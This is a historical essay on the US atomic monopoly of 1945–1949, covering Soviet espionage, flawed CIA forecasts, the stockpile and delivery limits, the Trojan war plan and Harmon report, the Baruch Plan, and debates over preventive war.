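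A short report about reactors may have helped the Soviet project more than many of the drawings did. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, which require enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from spies that the British and Americans were planning reactors that would use natural uranium and make plutonium for bombs. Kurchatov's team began to consider other arrangements and almost immediately found the lattice, in which lumps of uranium are spaced through the graphite.

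The American government itself published some of the same information in the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945. The report described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out the method of compressing plutonium with explosives. Groves had commissioned it to make clear what scientists could discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing.

Soviet scientists already knew most of what was in the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of its bomb project, but it helped them check their spies' reports. Comparing two editions sentence by sentence also alerted them to reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down, because the second edition omitted a remark about it.

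Using the bomb on Hiroshima necessarily revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb could be built. Ord compares the situation before then to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay, because a government could spend a fortune on a bomb and get nothing. After August 1945, Stalin knew that enough money and effort would produce one.

The Soviet project also drew on German uranium and German scientists. Kurchatov thought captured German uranium had brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The German scientists who went to the Soviet Union probably mattered less to the first bomb. Nikolaus Riehl and his team helped directly by making uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. But Gustav Hertz, Manfred von Ardenne and others worked mainly on separating uranium-235, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

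Soviet physicists were also very good. They measured graphite correctly in 1940, when the British and Germans got it wrong, and worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. The Americans had overlooked this for two years, until the British told them. Spying could not spare Soviet engineers the work of building mines, a graphite industry and chemical plants in a country that the war had devastated.

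### How much time the spies saved

The usual estimate, given by Ord and by Burr (2009) in an introduction to declassified documents on the Soviet test, is that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years. Some writers say several years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the project learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of waiting for the Smyth Report. Alexei Kojevnikov, also a historian, thinks the main benefit was that Soviet scientists could avoid dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction.

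Historians differ on how much time spying saved the Soviet project, partly because they have to imagine the project without spies. They also disagree about which steps were holding it up. Bomb design and plutonium production happen in parallel, and the bomb is ready only when both are finished. If the plutonium takes 48 months and the design takes 40, the bomb still takes 48 months even if a spy cuts the design time to 20.

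Rhodes's estimate of two years saved therefore looks a little high. Kurchatov had so little uranium between 1943 and 1945 that he could not have built a graphite reactor even with perfect plans, although he could prepare for one. The design secrets may have saved even less time. The Soviet design bureau opened in April 1946, about 40 months before the first Soviet test, while Los Alamos had needed only about 27 months to produce a working plutonium bomb.

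Without its spies, the Soviet Union might have needed much longer than Los Alamos to design a plutonium bomb. Ord considers the design the hardest part of the American project, and thinks the Americans would not have finished in time without three exceptional experts. Producing plutonium may have been the slowest step in the Soviet project only because the spies had already made the design much easier. An estimate that spying saved about a year seems reasonable, but the evidence can't rule out two.

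Britain's experience suggests that knowing the design was not enough. British scientists were ahead of the Americans in theory in 1941, and some later worked at Los Alamos, so they probably knew at least as much about the bomb as the Soviet Union did. But Britain did not decide to build its own until January 1947, and tested it in October 1952, 87 months after the first American test and 37 months after the first Soviet one. France first tested a bomb in February 1960 and China in October 1964, 175 and 231 months after the United States. Neither had a program on the Soviet scale in the 1940s, and China began in the 1950s with Soviet help that Moscow later withdrew.

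### What the Americans expected

Groves thought the American monopoly might last twenty years, and in December 1945 he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. Other estimates were more accurate. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, met industrialists on 1 June 1945 and left believing that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

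American intelligence forecasts then got worse as the Soviet test approached:

| Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

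The analysts' worst mistake was to underestimate the Soviet supply of uranium ore. In December 1946 an engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a chemical works there was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The works was soon sending about 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Analysts calculated that this was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they reported that the calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors. But they discounted this evidence because they did not believe the Soviet Union had enough ore for the reactors. Steury explains that their figures for Soviet ore came from prewar geological surveys, and that they had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

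By July 1949, American analysts had little reason to expect uranium supply to delay the Soviet bomb for long. A State Department note that month estimated Soviet stocks at 1,325 tons of uranium oxide or more, which contains about twice as much uranium as the American wartime plutonium program had used. The analysts were now wrong about reactors. They had proof that the Soviet Union was making heavy water but "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. They concluded that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they were using only heavy-water reactors. The analysts did not rule out graphite, and gave mid-1950 as the earliest date because they suspected the Soviets had a plutonium extraction plant. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the plutonium for the first test in fact came from a graphite reactor, and that reactor had already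 been running for a year.

The analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1950.

An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949. Scientists needed almost three weeks to confirm what it was, and many people in Washington, including President Truman, at first doubted that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. On 20 September, a CIA office that was out of touch with this work issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

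The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. This was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had thought most probable was almost four years too late.

### Planning around a lead of unknown length

A lead is very hard to plan around when estimates of how long it will last are badly wrong. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which went to Truman that July, implied that the American monopoly would probably last another five years. The monopoly ended less than 14 months later. A three-year program to build more bombs and aircraft, started that July, would have seemed likely to finish well before the monopoly ended, but it would have finished almost two years afterward.

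The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb put *L* in the window formula, *L* + *D* − *P*, at about 96 months, but the actual figure was 49. If *D* is 12 months and *P* is 36, as in the earlier example, the CIA's date gives a window of about six years, while the actual date gives about two. A leader relying on the CIA's date could put off a decision for three years, believing that half the window was left, when it had already closed.

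A cautious government can plan around the earliest plausible date instead. In this case it would have been wrong by only ten months. But a government that always assumes the earliest date may rush to beat a rival that isn't racing, as the Americans did with Germany.

A rival also has good reasons to hide its progress. Burr explains that the Soviet government wanted to keep its test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own nuclear program, and that it did not know American aircraft were looking for radioactive debris. Those flights had become routine only that spring. If the Soviet Union had met its original target and tested a bomb around the beginning of 1948, the United States might have missed the test and kept planning as if it still had a monopoly.

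## What American atomic bombs did and could have done, 1945 to 1949

During its 49-month monopoly the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and made plans to drop many more on the Soviet Union. Japan surrendered within days, so the bomb is the century's best candidate for a lead that decided a war. Defeating the Soviet Union would have been much harder, and for most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs.

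### Japan's surrender

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. By common estimates, about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki by the end of the year, but both figures are uncertain. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan late on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours.

The six members of Japan's supreme war council met on the morning of 9 August and split evenly. Three would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid an occupation. News of Nagasaki arrived during the meeting but did not break the deadlock. Emperor Hirohito broke it early the next morning by choosing surrender. He had to intervene again on 14 August, after the Allies gave a vague reply about his future.

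Historians disagree about what moved Japan's leaders to surrender. In *Racing the Enemy*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the Soviet attack than to the atomic bombs. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms, and the attack ended that hope. Their war council had let three days pass after Hiroshima without meeting, but it met within half a day of the Soviet invasion. American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities without forcing a surrender.

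Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bomb than to the Soviet attack. Asada points out that Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the attack, that the war had to end. The prime minister tried to call the council that day, but one member was unavailable. Hirohito's own statements don't settle which event mattered more. In his broadcast to the nation he blamed "a new and most cruel bomb", but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet attack and left out the bomb.

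The atomic bombings and the Soviet entry into the war came so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects. The emperor's conversation with his foreign minister on 8 August suggests that the bomb was enough to persuade him to end the war, but the army might have resisted him for longer if it could still have hoped for Soviet help.

Japan was going to lose the war with or without the atomic bomb. It had lost most of its navy, and an American blockade had cut off most of its imports. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Frank and others reject this conclusion. But even if the survey was too optimistic, the bomb decided the war only in a limited sense, because it changed the date of the surrender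 and perhaps made an invasion unnecessary but did not change who won.

Japan was also an unusually easy target. American bombers had bases within range and met little resistance by August 1945. By contrast, the Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe, and most of its industry was far from any American base. Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, observes that bombing has a poor record of breaking civilian morale, though Hiroshima and Nagasaki may be exceptions.

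### How many bombs there were

The official stockpile figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Many books and websites use a different set, from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group.

| | Official count | NRDC, end of year |
|---|---|---|
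| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

*The Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Design* (Germain 1991) gives 30 June as the usual date for the official counts, although the 1945 figure is probably for 31 December. Six months makes a big difference when a stockpile is growing this quickly. The NRDC figures seem to be derived from the official ones, since each is the midpoint between that year's official figure and the next year's, rounded up where necessary. For example, 110 is halfway between 50 and 170. The official figures are therefore better to use.

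Production almost stopped after the war. The Department of Energy counts only four bombs built in 1947, compared with 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Many scientists had left, and Congress spent months debating who should control the program. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) describes what the new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947 as "little more than the remnants" of the wartime organization.

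The plutonium reactors at Hanford were also deteriorating, because radiation was making their graphite swell and bend the channels that held the fuel. Engineers shut down the oldest reactor in March 1946 to save it for later and ran the other two at lower power. Hanford also produced the polonium for the bombs' initiators. Polonium loses half its radioactivity in about four and a half months, so the United States needed a working reactor to keep its existing bombs usable, even if it built no new ones.

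Very few people knew any of this. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had created the commission, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Many of the officers who planned the bombing did not know until late 1947. When President Truman heard the true figure that year, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray", according to Abrahamson, who has written about the Army unit that learned to assemble the bombs.

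### Getting a bomb to its target

The Air Force could have used fewer bombs than the official count, because the bombs were kept as unassembled parts. The historian David Rosenberg estimates that in April 1947 the United States had parts for about seven complete bombs, with none assembled.

The standard bomb was the Fat Man, the type used on Nagasaki. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, later said, "we had lousy bombs". The Fat Man could not stay assembled for long. Its batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days. Recharging them meant removing the bomb's outer casing, and after one recharge they had to be replaced. The plutonium gave off enough heat to soften the surrounding explosives within hours, so crews had to insert it late in assembly.

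In August 1946 Bradbury warned that the greatest weakness was the lack of people who could assemble a bomb quickly. He thought training a crew would take longer than making the parts. The Army had just begun to train about sixty young engineers at Sandia Base in New Mexico. They divided the work among nuclear, electrical and mechanical teams and cut the assembly time from days to hours. In November 1947 they flew the parts of six bombs by a roundabout route to an airfield in Utah, assembled them in a portable building and gave them to a bomber group. The group dropped one without its plutonium, and the explosives went off at the right height. But Abrahamson says a war would have needed a few dozen such assembly teams.

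Aircraft were scarce too. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts only 22 bombers able to carry atomic bombs in 1947. They were B-29s, which could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and return, so the plans depended on airfields in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. The Cairo-Suez area had one runway longer than 7,000 feet, and planners doubted it could handle a fully loaded B-29. They called the runways in Britain "inadequate for the B-29 and marginal for the B-50", a newer bomber. Air Force leaders privately accepted that crews sent to some targets would not have enough fuel to return.

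Crews might also have failed to find their targets. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of more than 5,000 possible targets worldwide, including 4,000 industrial ones in the Soviet Union, but the photographs and maps were often old or wrong. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949 and relied heavily on interviews with former soldiers in Germany, Austria and Japan who had fought the Soviet army.

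By 1950 the aircraft shortage had eased a good deal. Germain counts 264 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs that July, including some B-36s, which could reach the Soviet Union from North America. But only 44 percent of the bomber force's aircraft had been ready for combat during 1949, and crews were still stripping stored B-29s for parts.

### The war plans

Since September 1945, military planners had asked for far more bombs than existed. That month a study from the office of Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces proposed a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal of 466. To reach the larger figure, the planners allowed about three bombs for each of 66 Soviet cities, added 20 for canals, straits and enemy bases, and divided the total by 0.48 because they expected just over half the bombs to fail, miss or go down with their aircraft. General Groves thought the numbers were too high.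 He replied that one bomb was usually enough for a city, and argued that Hiroshima no longer existed as a city even though the bomb had totally destroyed only part of it.

The later plans were smaller, but at first they also required more bombs or aircraft than the country had. Most of the figures below come from Battle.

| Plan | Date | Bombs in the opening attack | Cities | Official stockpile, middle of that year |
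|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pincher | October 1946 | Not fixed | 17 | 9 |
| Broiler | 1947 | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Halfmoon | Spring 1948 | 50 to 70 | About 20 | 50 |
| Trojan | January 1949 | 133 to 147 | 70 | 170 |

Halfmoon and Trojan have ranges because Rosenberg gives lower totals than Battle for both. Pincher concentrated on oil because 17 cities accounted for about two-thirds of Soviet production. An Air Force general admitted that there would not be enough planes "at any time in the near future" to use all the bases in the plan. Broiler allotted seven of its 34 bombs to Moscow. Its planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, about eight times the real number. The United States did not have enough bombs for Broiler until 1948, and it had enough for Trojan only in the last months of its atomic monopoly.

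None of the plans called for holding Western Europe with bombs alone. Planners estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its allies 75 more, against fewer than 20 American and Western European divisions. Under Halfmoon, the Western armies would retreat to the Rhine while the bombers attacked Soviet industry. Abrahamson reports an estimate that Soviet troops could reach the Rhine in a day. According to the intelligence estimate behind Trojan, the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe, Scandinavia, Turkey and the Middle East within about 90 days.

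These forecasts were probably too gloomy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that only about a third of the 175 Soviet divisions were at full strength, and that many troops were busy with occupation and reconstruction. If he is right, the bombers might have had more time than the planners expected. Nobody had told the officers who wrote the forecasts how large the American atomic attack would be.

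### The Harmon report

In October 1948 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked the military chiefs what the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would accomplish. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the attack plan, called Trojan. The committee reported in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet atomic test.

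The Trojan war plan called for attacks on 70 cities in about 30 days. The Air Force knew enough about 30 of them to bomb them within two weeks, and it would photograph the other 40 after the war began. The Harmon committee had orders to assume that every bomb reached its target. It also assumed an aiming error of 3,000 feet, a figure that appears in the original typescript of its report but is missing from some copies.

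On those assumptions, the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. Of the 28 million people in the 70 cities, it could kill 2.7 million and injure up to 4 million more. The committee expected oil refining to suffer most, with severe damage to 60 to 75 percent of capacity and to nearly all production of aviation fuel. It expected almost no damage to electric power. The Soviet Union could eventually repair much of the damage unless more attacks followed.

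The committee thought the attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would instead confirm Soviet propaganda and make most Soviet people more willing to fight. It also would not "seriously" slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe and the Middle East, because the Soviet army already had enough supplies for them. Shortages, especially of fuel, would weaken Soviet forces later.

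The committee found that the attack probably would not hit the Soviet atomic program. It did not know enough about any Soviet atomic site to assign bombs to it, and did not expect the bombs on the 70 cities to destroy much of the program by accident. For a country trying to keep its atomic monopoly, this may have been the most serious gap in the plan.

The committee itself called the precision of its industrial figures "unrealistic". Its psychological forecast was an informed guess, as the military chiefs pointed out when they reviewed it, but it agreed with recent experience. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war with Germany without surrendering, and German war production had kept rising under Allied bombing until 1944. The conclusion that the bombing would not win the war is more credible because two Air Force officers signed the report, even though the Navy was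 competing with their service for money and wanted to show that the bombers would fail.

The report still called the bomb the only way to do serious damage to Soviet war industry quickly, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible early in a war. Other Allied forces would then have to exploit the shock.

### A rough count of bombs on target

Harmon's committee also estimated the effect if fewer bombs arrived:

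| Share of Trojan's bombs delivered | Soviet urban area damaged | Deaths | Other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 9 percent | 750,000 | 1 million |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| 75 percent | 27 percent | 2.25 million | 3 million |
| 100 percent | 35 percent | 3 million | 4 million |

The urban area includes places with only superficial damage, and the last row rounds up the 2.7 million deaths. To use the table, we need a rough estimate of how many bombs would have exploded on target. That number is *N* × *a* × *r* × *h*, where *N* is the number of bombs in the stockpile, *a* is the share that crews assemble and launch, *r* is the share of those that reach the target area, and *h* is the share of those that hit the right place and explode.

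| | 1947 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, official stockpile | 13 | 299 |
| *a*, assembled and launched (assumed) | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| *r*, reach the target area (assumed) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *h*, hit and explode (assumed) | 1/2 | 7/10 |
| Bombs on target | 2 | 98 |

Only the stockpile figures are facts. The value of *a* for 1947 comes from the November exercise, in which the new teams handled six bombs, or about half the stockpile. The value of *r* comes from Offtackle, a later plan to drop 220 bombs on 104 cities. A Pentagon group studied the plan in early 1950 and expected the Air Force to lose a third of its bombers at night and half by day. The value of *h* is little more than a guess, and lower for 1947 because the maps were worse. For 1950, *r* times *h* comes to 47 percent, close to the 48 percent that Norstad's planners assumed in 1945.

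The 1947 result is two bombs, the number the United States had used on Japan. Better delivery would not have helped much, since even a perfect attack could have used only 13. By 1950 delivery mattered a great deal. The same Pentagon group thought the Air Force could support only a third of the flights Offtackle required. If that also limited the atomic flights, *a* would be 1/3 and the total would fall from 98 to about 47. Commanders would have given atomic bombs priority, so the total would probably have been higher than that.

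The monopoly was over by 1950, so its most favorable moment was the middle of 1949. An attack then with 170 bombs, at the delivery rates assumed for 1950, would have landed about 56 on their targets, nearly 40 percent of Trojan's 147. On the committee's scale, they would have killed about 1.1 million people. By the committee's reasoning, this would have been even less likely to force a surrender than the full Trojan attack.

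### Could the monopoly have been made decisive?

In 1949, the United States could probably have destroyed large parts of several dozen cities with atomic bombs. Battle calls its atomic force before 1950 a "paper tiger", which is fair for 1946 and 1947 but too harsh for 1949.

The reply is that the United States had few bombs because it chose not to build more. On 30 July 1945 Groves told the Army's chief of staff to expect three or four bombs in September and seven in December, with a further increase in 1946. At seven a month from January 1946, the United States would have built 126 bombs by the middle of 1947, almost ten times its actual stockpile. According to *Creating the Cold War*, a chapter in a history of the American weapons program, the weapons complex had about 55,000 workers in 1947, down from 125,000 at the wartime peak. By 1952 it had more than 142,000. Moody dates the decision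 to build a strong atomic bombing force to the end of 1947, and even then Truman kept the military budget tight.

Groves's forecast was too optimistic if it depended on running the Hanford reactors at full power, since their graphite was failing. But the wartime program had its first large reactor only two years after it began. If the government had ordered replacements at the end of 1945, they could probably have been running by early 1948. The first new reactor started in 1949. The assembly plants, initiator factories and training schools that opened between 1946 and 1949 could also have opened sooner, because they needed money and staff more than new science.

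More bombs would have helped only if the Air Force could deliver them. A stockpile of 126 would have put 21 bombs on target at the delivery rates assumed for 1947, and 41 at those for 1950. The United States would therefore have had to expand its bomber force, bases and intelligence along with its stockpile, during years when millions of servicemen wanted to go home.

Even then it is unclear how many bombs would have been enough. Abrahamson cites an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the numbers of nuclear weapons the military asked for during the Cold War were arbitrary, and the figure of 400 may have been too. The official count passed 400 between mid-1950 and mid-1951, when it reached 438. If we use mid-1951, *P* in the window formula *L* + *D* − *P* was about 71 months, far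 longer than the 36 months in the earlier example. Since *L* was 49, the window would have opened only if the Soviet Union needed more than 22 months after its first test to build a force that could deter an attack. It may well have needed longer, but by then the United States would have had superiority instead of a monopoly.

An all-out effort might have brought *P* down to about 40 months, the end of 1948, and opened a window before the Soviet test. This seems possible, but only if almost everything had gone well. The Americans would also have had to achieve their war aims in that window. Those aims, quoted by Harmon and colleagues, included ending Soviet control of other countries and making sure that no future Russian government could fight an aggressive war. Bombs could have wrecked the refineries and steelworks, but the aims would also have required armies to drive Soviet troops out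 of Europe and inspectors to find the hidden reactors.

The United States would probably have won a long war with the Soviet Union, because it could have kept making atomic bombs while Soviet industry shrank. The bomb would have been only one of the reasons, since the United States also had a much larger economy, a dominant navy and factories that Soviet bombers could hardly reach. Western Europe might have spent much of that war under Soviet occupation.

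## Why the United States did not enforce its atomic monopoly

More bombs would have helped only if an American president had been willing to use them or threaten to. Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have made its monopoly permanent. It could have built as many bombs as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival program, carrying out the threat if necessary. Or it could have traded its bombs for a strong world authority, a United Nations without vetoes that held the only nuclear weapons and could stop anyone else from making them. Both ideas had supporters at the time. The United States never tried force, and in 1946 it offered a weaker version of the trade, which failed.

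### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, took charge of a committee on controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company, led its technical advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Their work, published in March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic plants, because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made bomb material. Countries would get small amounts for peaceful uses. Inspection would then be easier, because any uranium mine outside the authority would break the rules, whatever its owner's intentions. The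 authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if a government seized the plants on its own soil, the others would be alerted and would still have theirs.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch insisted that any country that broke the agreement would be punished, and that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. The United States would also keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked Baruch's changes. Acheson thought the only useful safeguard was early warning, because a great power that cheated could be punished only by war, whatever the voting rules.

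Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

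The Soviet Union had reasonable grounds for objecting to the plan. As Bostrom notes, the United States and its friends could easily outvote it at the United Nations. The plan would also have brought foreign managers into a closed country. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adds that the United States would have kept a hidden advantage even after giving up its bombs. As the only country that had already built one, it would probably have been the first to build another if the agreement had broken down.

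A different version of Baruch's plan might not have passed either. Dropping his changes would have met the objection about the veto, but the foreign-run mines and plants were already in the original report. Stalin had also started his crash program ten months before Baruch spoke. The publisher's summary of a history by Craig and Radchenko describes him as sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, and willing to "stop at nothing" to get his own. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, so it would hardly have agreed to destroy the American bombs first and arrange inspections later.

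Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, so both were unlikely to accept any version of the plan. A looser agreement might have passed, but it would not have stopped a secret Soviet program. Even Baruch's version would have created a much weaker authority than the one Bostrom describes, because the United Nations would have had no atomic bombs of its own and would have relied on members willing to fight to punish a violator.

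### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to combine the two approaches by threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces how his position changed:

| Date | What Russell said or wrote | Did he expect the Soviet Union to yield? |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945, private letter | An American war on Russia could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not applicable |
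| October 1945, article | Invite the Soviet Union into a world confederation, and consider war justified if it refuses | Moderately hopeful in other statements that autumn |
| December 1947, speech | Tell it to join a Western alliance on agreed terms or face war | Probably |
| March 1948, article | Threaten war | "No opinion" |
| May 1948, private letter | Communism "must be wiped out" and world government established | Not without war |
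| November 1948, school talk | If Soviet policy does not change, war before it has the bomb is better than war afterward or submission | Not stated |

Perkins argues that Russell's public position was milder than his critics have claimed, because someone who threatens war and expects the other side to back down is not recommending war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, similarly calls the threat a strategy for preventing war. Douglas Lackey, another Russell scholar, thinks there is almost no difference between threatening war and recommending it when the ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty.

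Lackey's objection is strong. The threat would have been fairly safe only if Stalin was likely to give in, and by early 1948 Russell had begun to doubt that he would. Russell also accepted that the threat might have to be carried out. In 1959 he told an interviewer that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". A year later the recipient of the May 1948 letter published it, and in 1959 Russell said of the charge, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Perkins thinks the earlier denials were accurate if they meant that Russell had never urged an unconditional attack. He suspects that Russell then admitted to the milder position partly to draw attention away from the letter.

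The evidence about the mathematician John von Neumann is thinner. The usual quotation, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", comes from an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death. Blair dated the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended, but did not say who had heard it. The words are secondhand and may have been a joke, but they fit von Neumann's known opinions. He told a Senate committee that he was more militaristic than most people, and in 1951 he wrote to a friend that a total war with the Soviet Union was very probable. Blair also wrote that von Neumann had wanted to use atomic weapons before the Soviet Union had any, but gave no quotation from those years to support this.

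### The debate inside the government, 1946 to 1954

General Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if Americans were "truly realistic instead of idealistic", they would allow no country outside a firm alliance to have atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's ability to make them before it became a threat. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged Congress to treat preparations for an atomic attack as aggression, so that the president could strike first. According to Gentile, a historian of strategic bombing, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

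The war plans were less aggressive than some of this talk. Perkins describes Broiler and Trojan as plans for surprise attacks, but both were plans for a war that the Soviet Union had started.

After the Soviet test of 1949, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. NSC 68, the resulting paper of April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it for two main reasons. First, an atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Second, many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive".

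The argument became public that summer, after the Korean War began. In an August speech, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said that the United States should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace", as quoted in Time's *Background For War*. The government disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases if ordered to. Anderson had lectured in favor of such an attack for years without much notice. Truman then said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

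The idea returned under President Eisenhower. Gilbert recounts in *Preempt or Prevent* that a committee led by the retired general James Doolittle recommended in 1953 that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum. That September, Eisenhower wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". In May 1954, a study group working for the military chiefs suggested that the government consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger, but the head of the Army objected strongly.

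Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In June 1954 he told a group of officers that victory would leave a ruined and starving region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and asked what anyone would do with it. By the end of the year, official policy ruled out preventive war and any attempt to provoke a war.

### Quester's case

The political scientist George Quester argues in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) that the option deserved much more thought than it received. He also seems to have written the 2008 Pentagon study. The released copy hides the author's name, but its chapters match those of Quester's *Preemption, Prevention and Proliferation* (2009).

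Quester starts from an inconsistency. Strategists say a country needs a second-strike capability because a rival might otherwise attack it. Yet the Soviet Union had no such capability before 1949, and people say that "of course" the United States would not have attacked it. If that is true, something other than fear of retaliation was restraining the United States.

He then asks why the United States did not impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another. It had just done something similar to Japan, which surrendered and was then occupied fairly mildly. Carrying out the threat would have killed a terrible number of people, but it might have prevented a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs.

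The Office of Net Assessment study finds the usual explanations for American restraint incomplete. A shortage of bombs would not explain why the government did not build more, and the Soviet army's ability to overrun Europe would not explain why the West disarmed so quickly. Even if leaders thought the monopoly would last ten years instead of four or five, they had reason to plan for its end. The study concludes that the main cause was the American belief that whoever starts a war is in the wrong.

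A simple formula shows what the case for an ultimatum depends on. Suppose the ultimatum leads to war with probability *p*, and that war kills *A* people. Without it, there is a probability *q* of a later war between two nuclear powers, which kills *B* people. The ultimatum, whether it succeeds peacefully or through war, lowers the probability of that later war to *r*. Counting only deaths, the ultimatum is worthwhile if

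*p* × *A* < (*q* − *r*) × *B*.

With invented figures of 0.5 for *p*, 10 million for *A* and 200 million for *B*, the ultimatum has to lower the chance of the later war by more than 2.5 percentage points. If *p* is 0.9 and *A* is 30 million, which might be closer to the toll of a long war across Europe, the threshold rises to 13.5 points. Nobody in 1948 could have estimated these numbers with any confidence, but on this reasoning a small chance of a huge later war can justify a lot of violence. Many people would take that as an argument against the reasoning, since it can justify killing civilians whose government has not attacked anyone.

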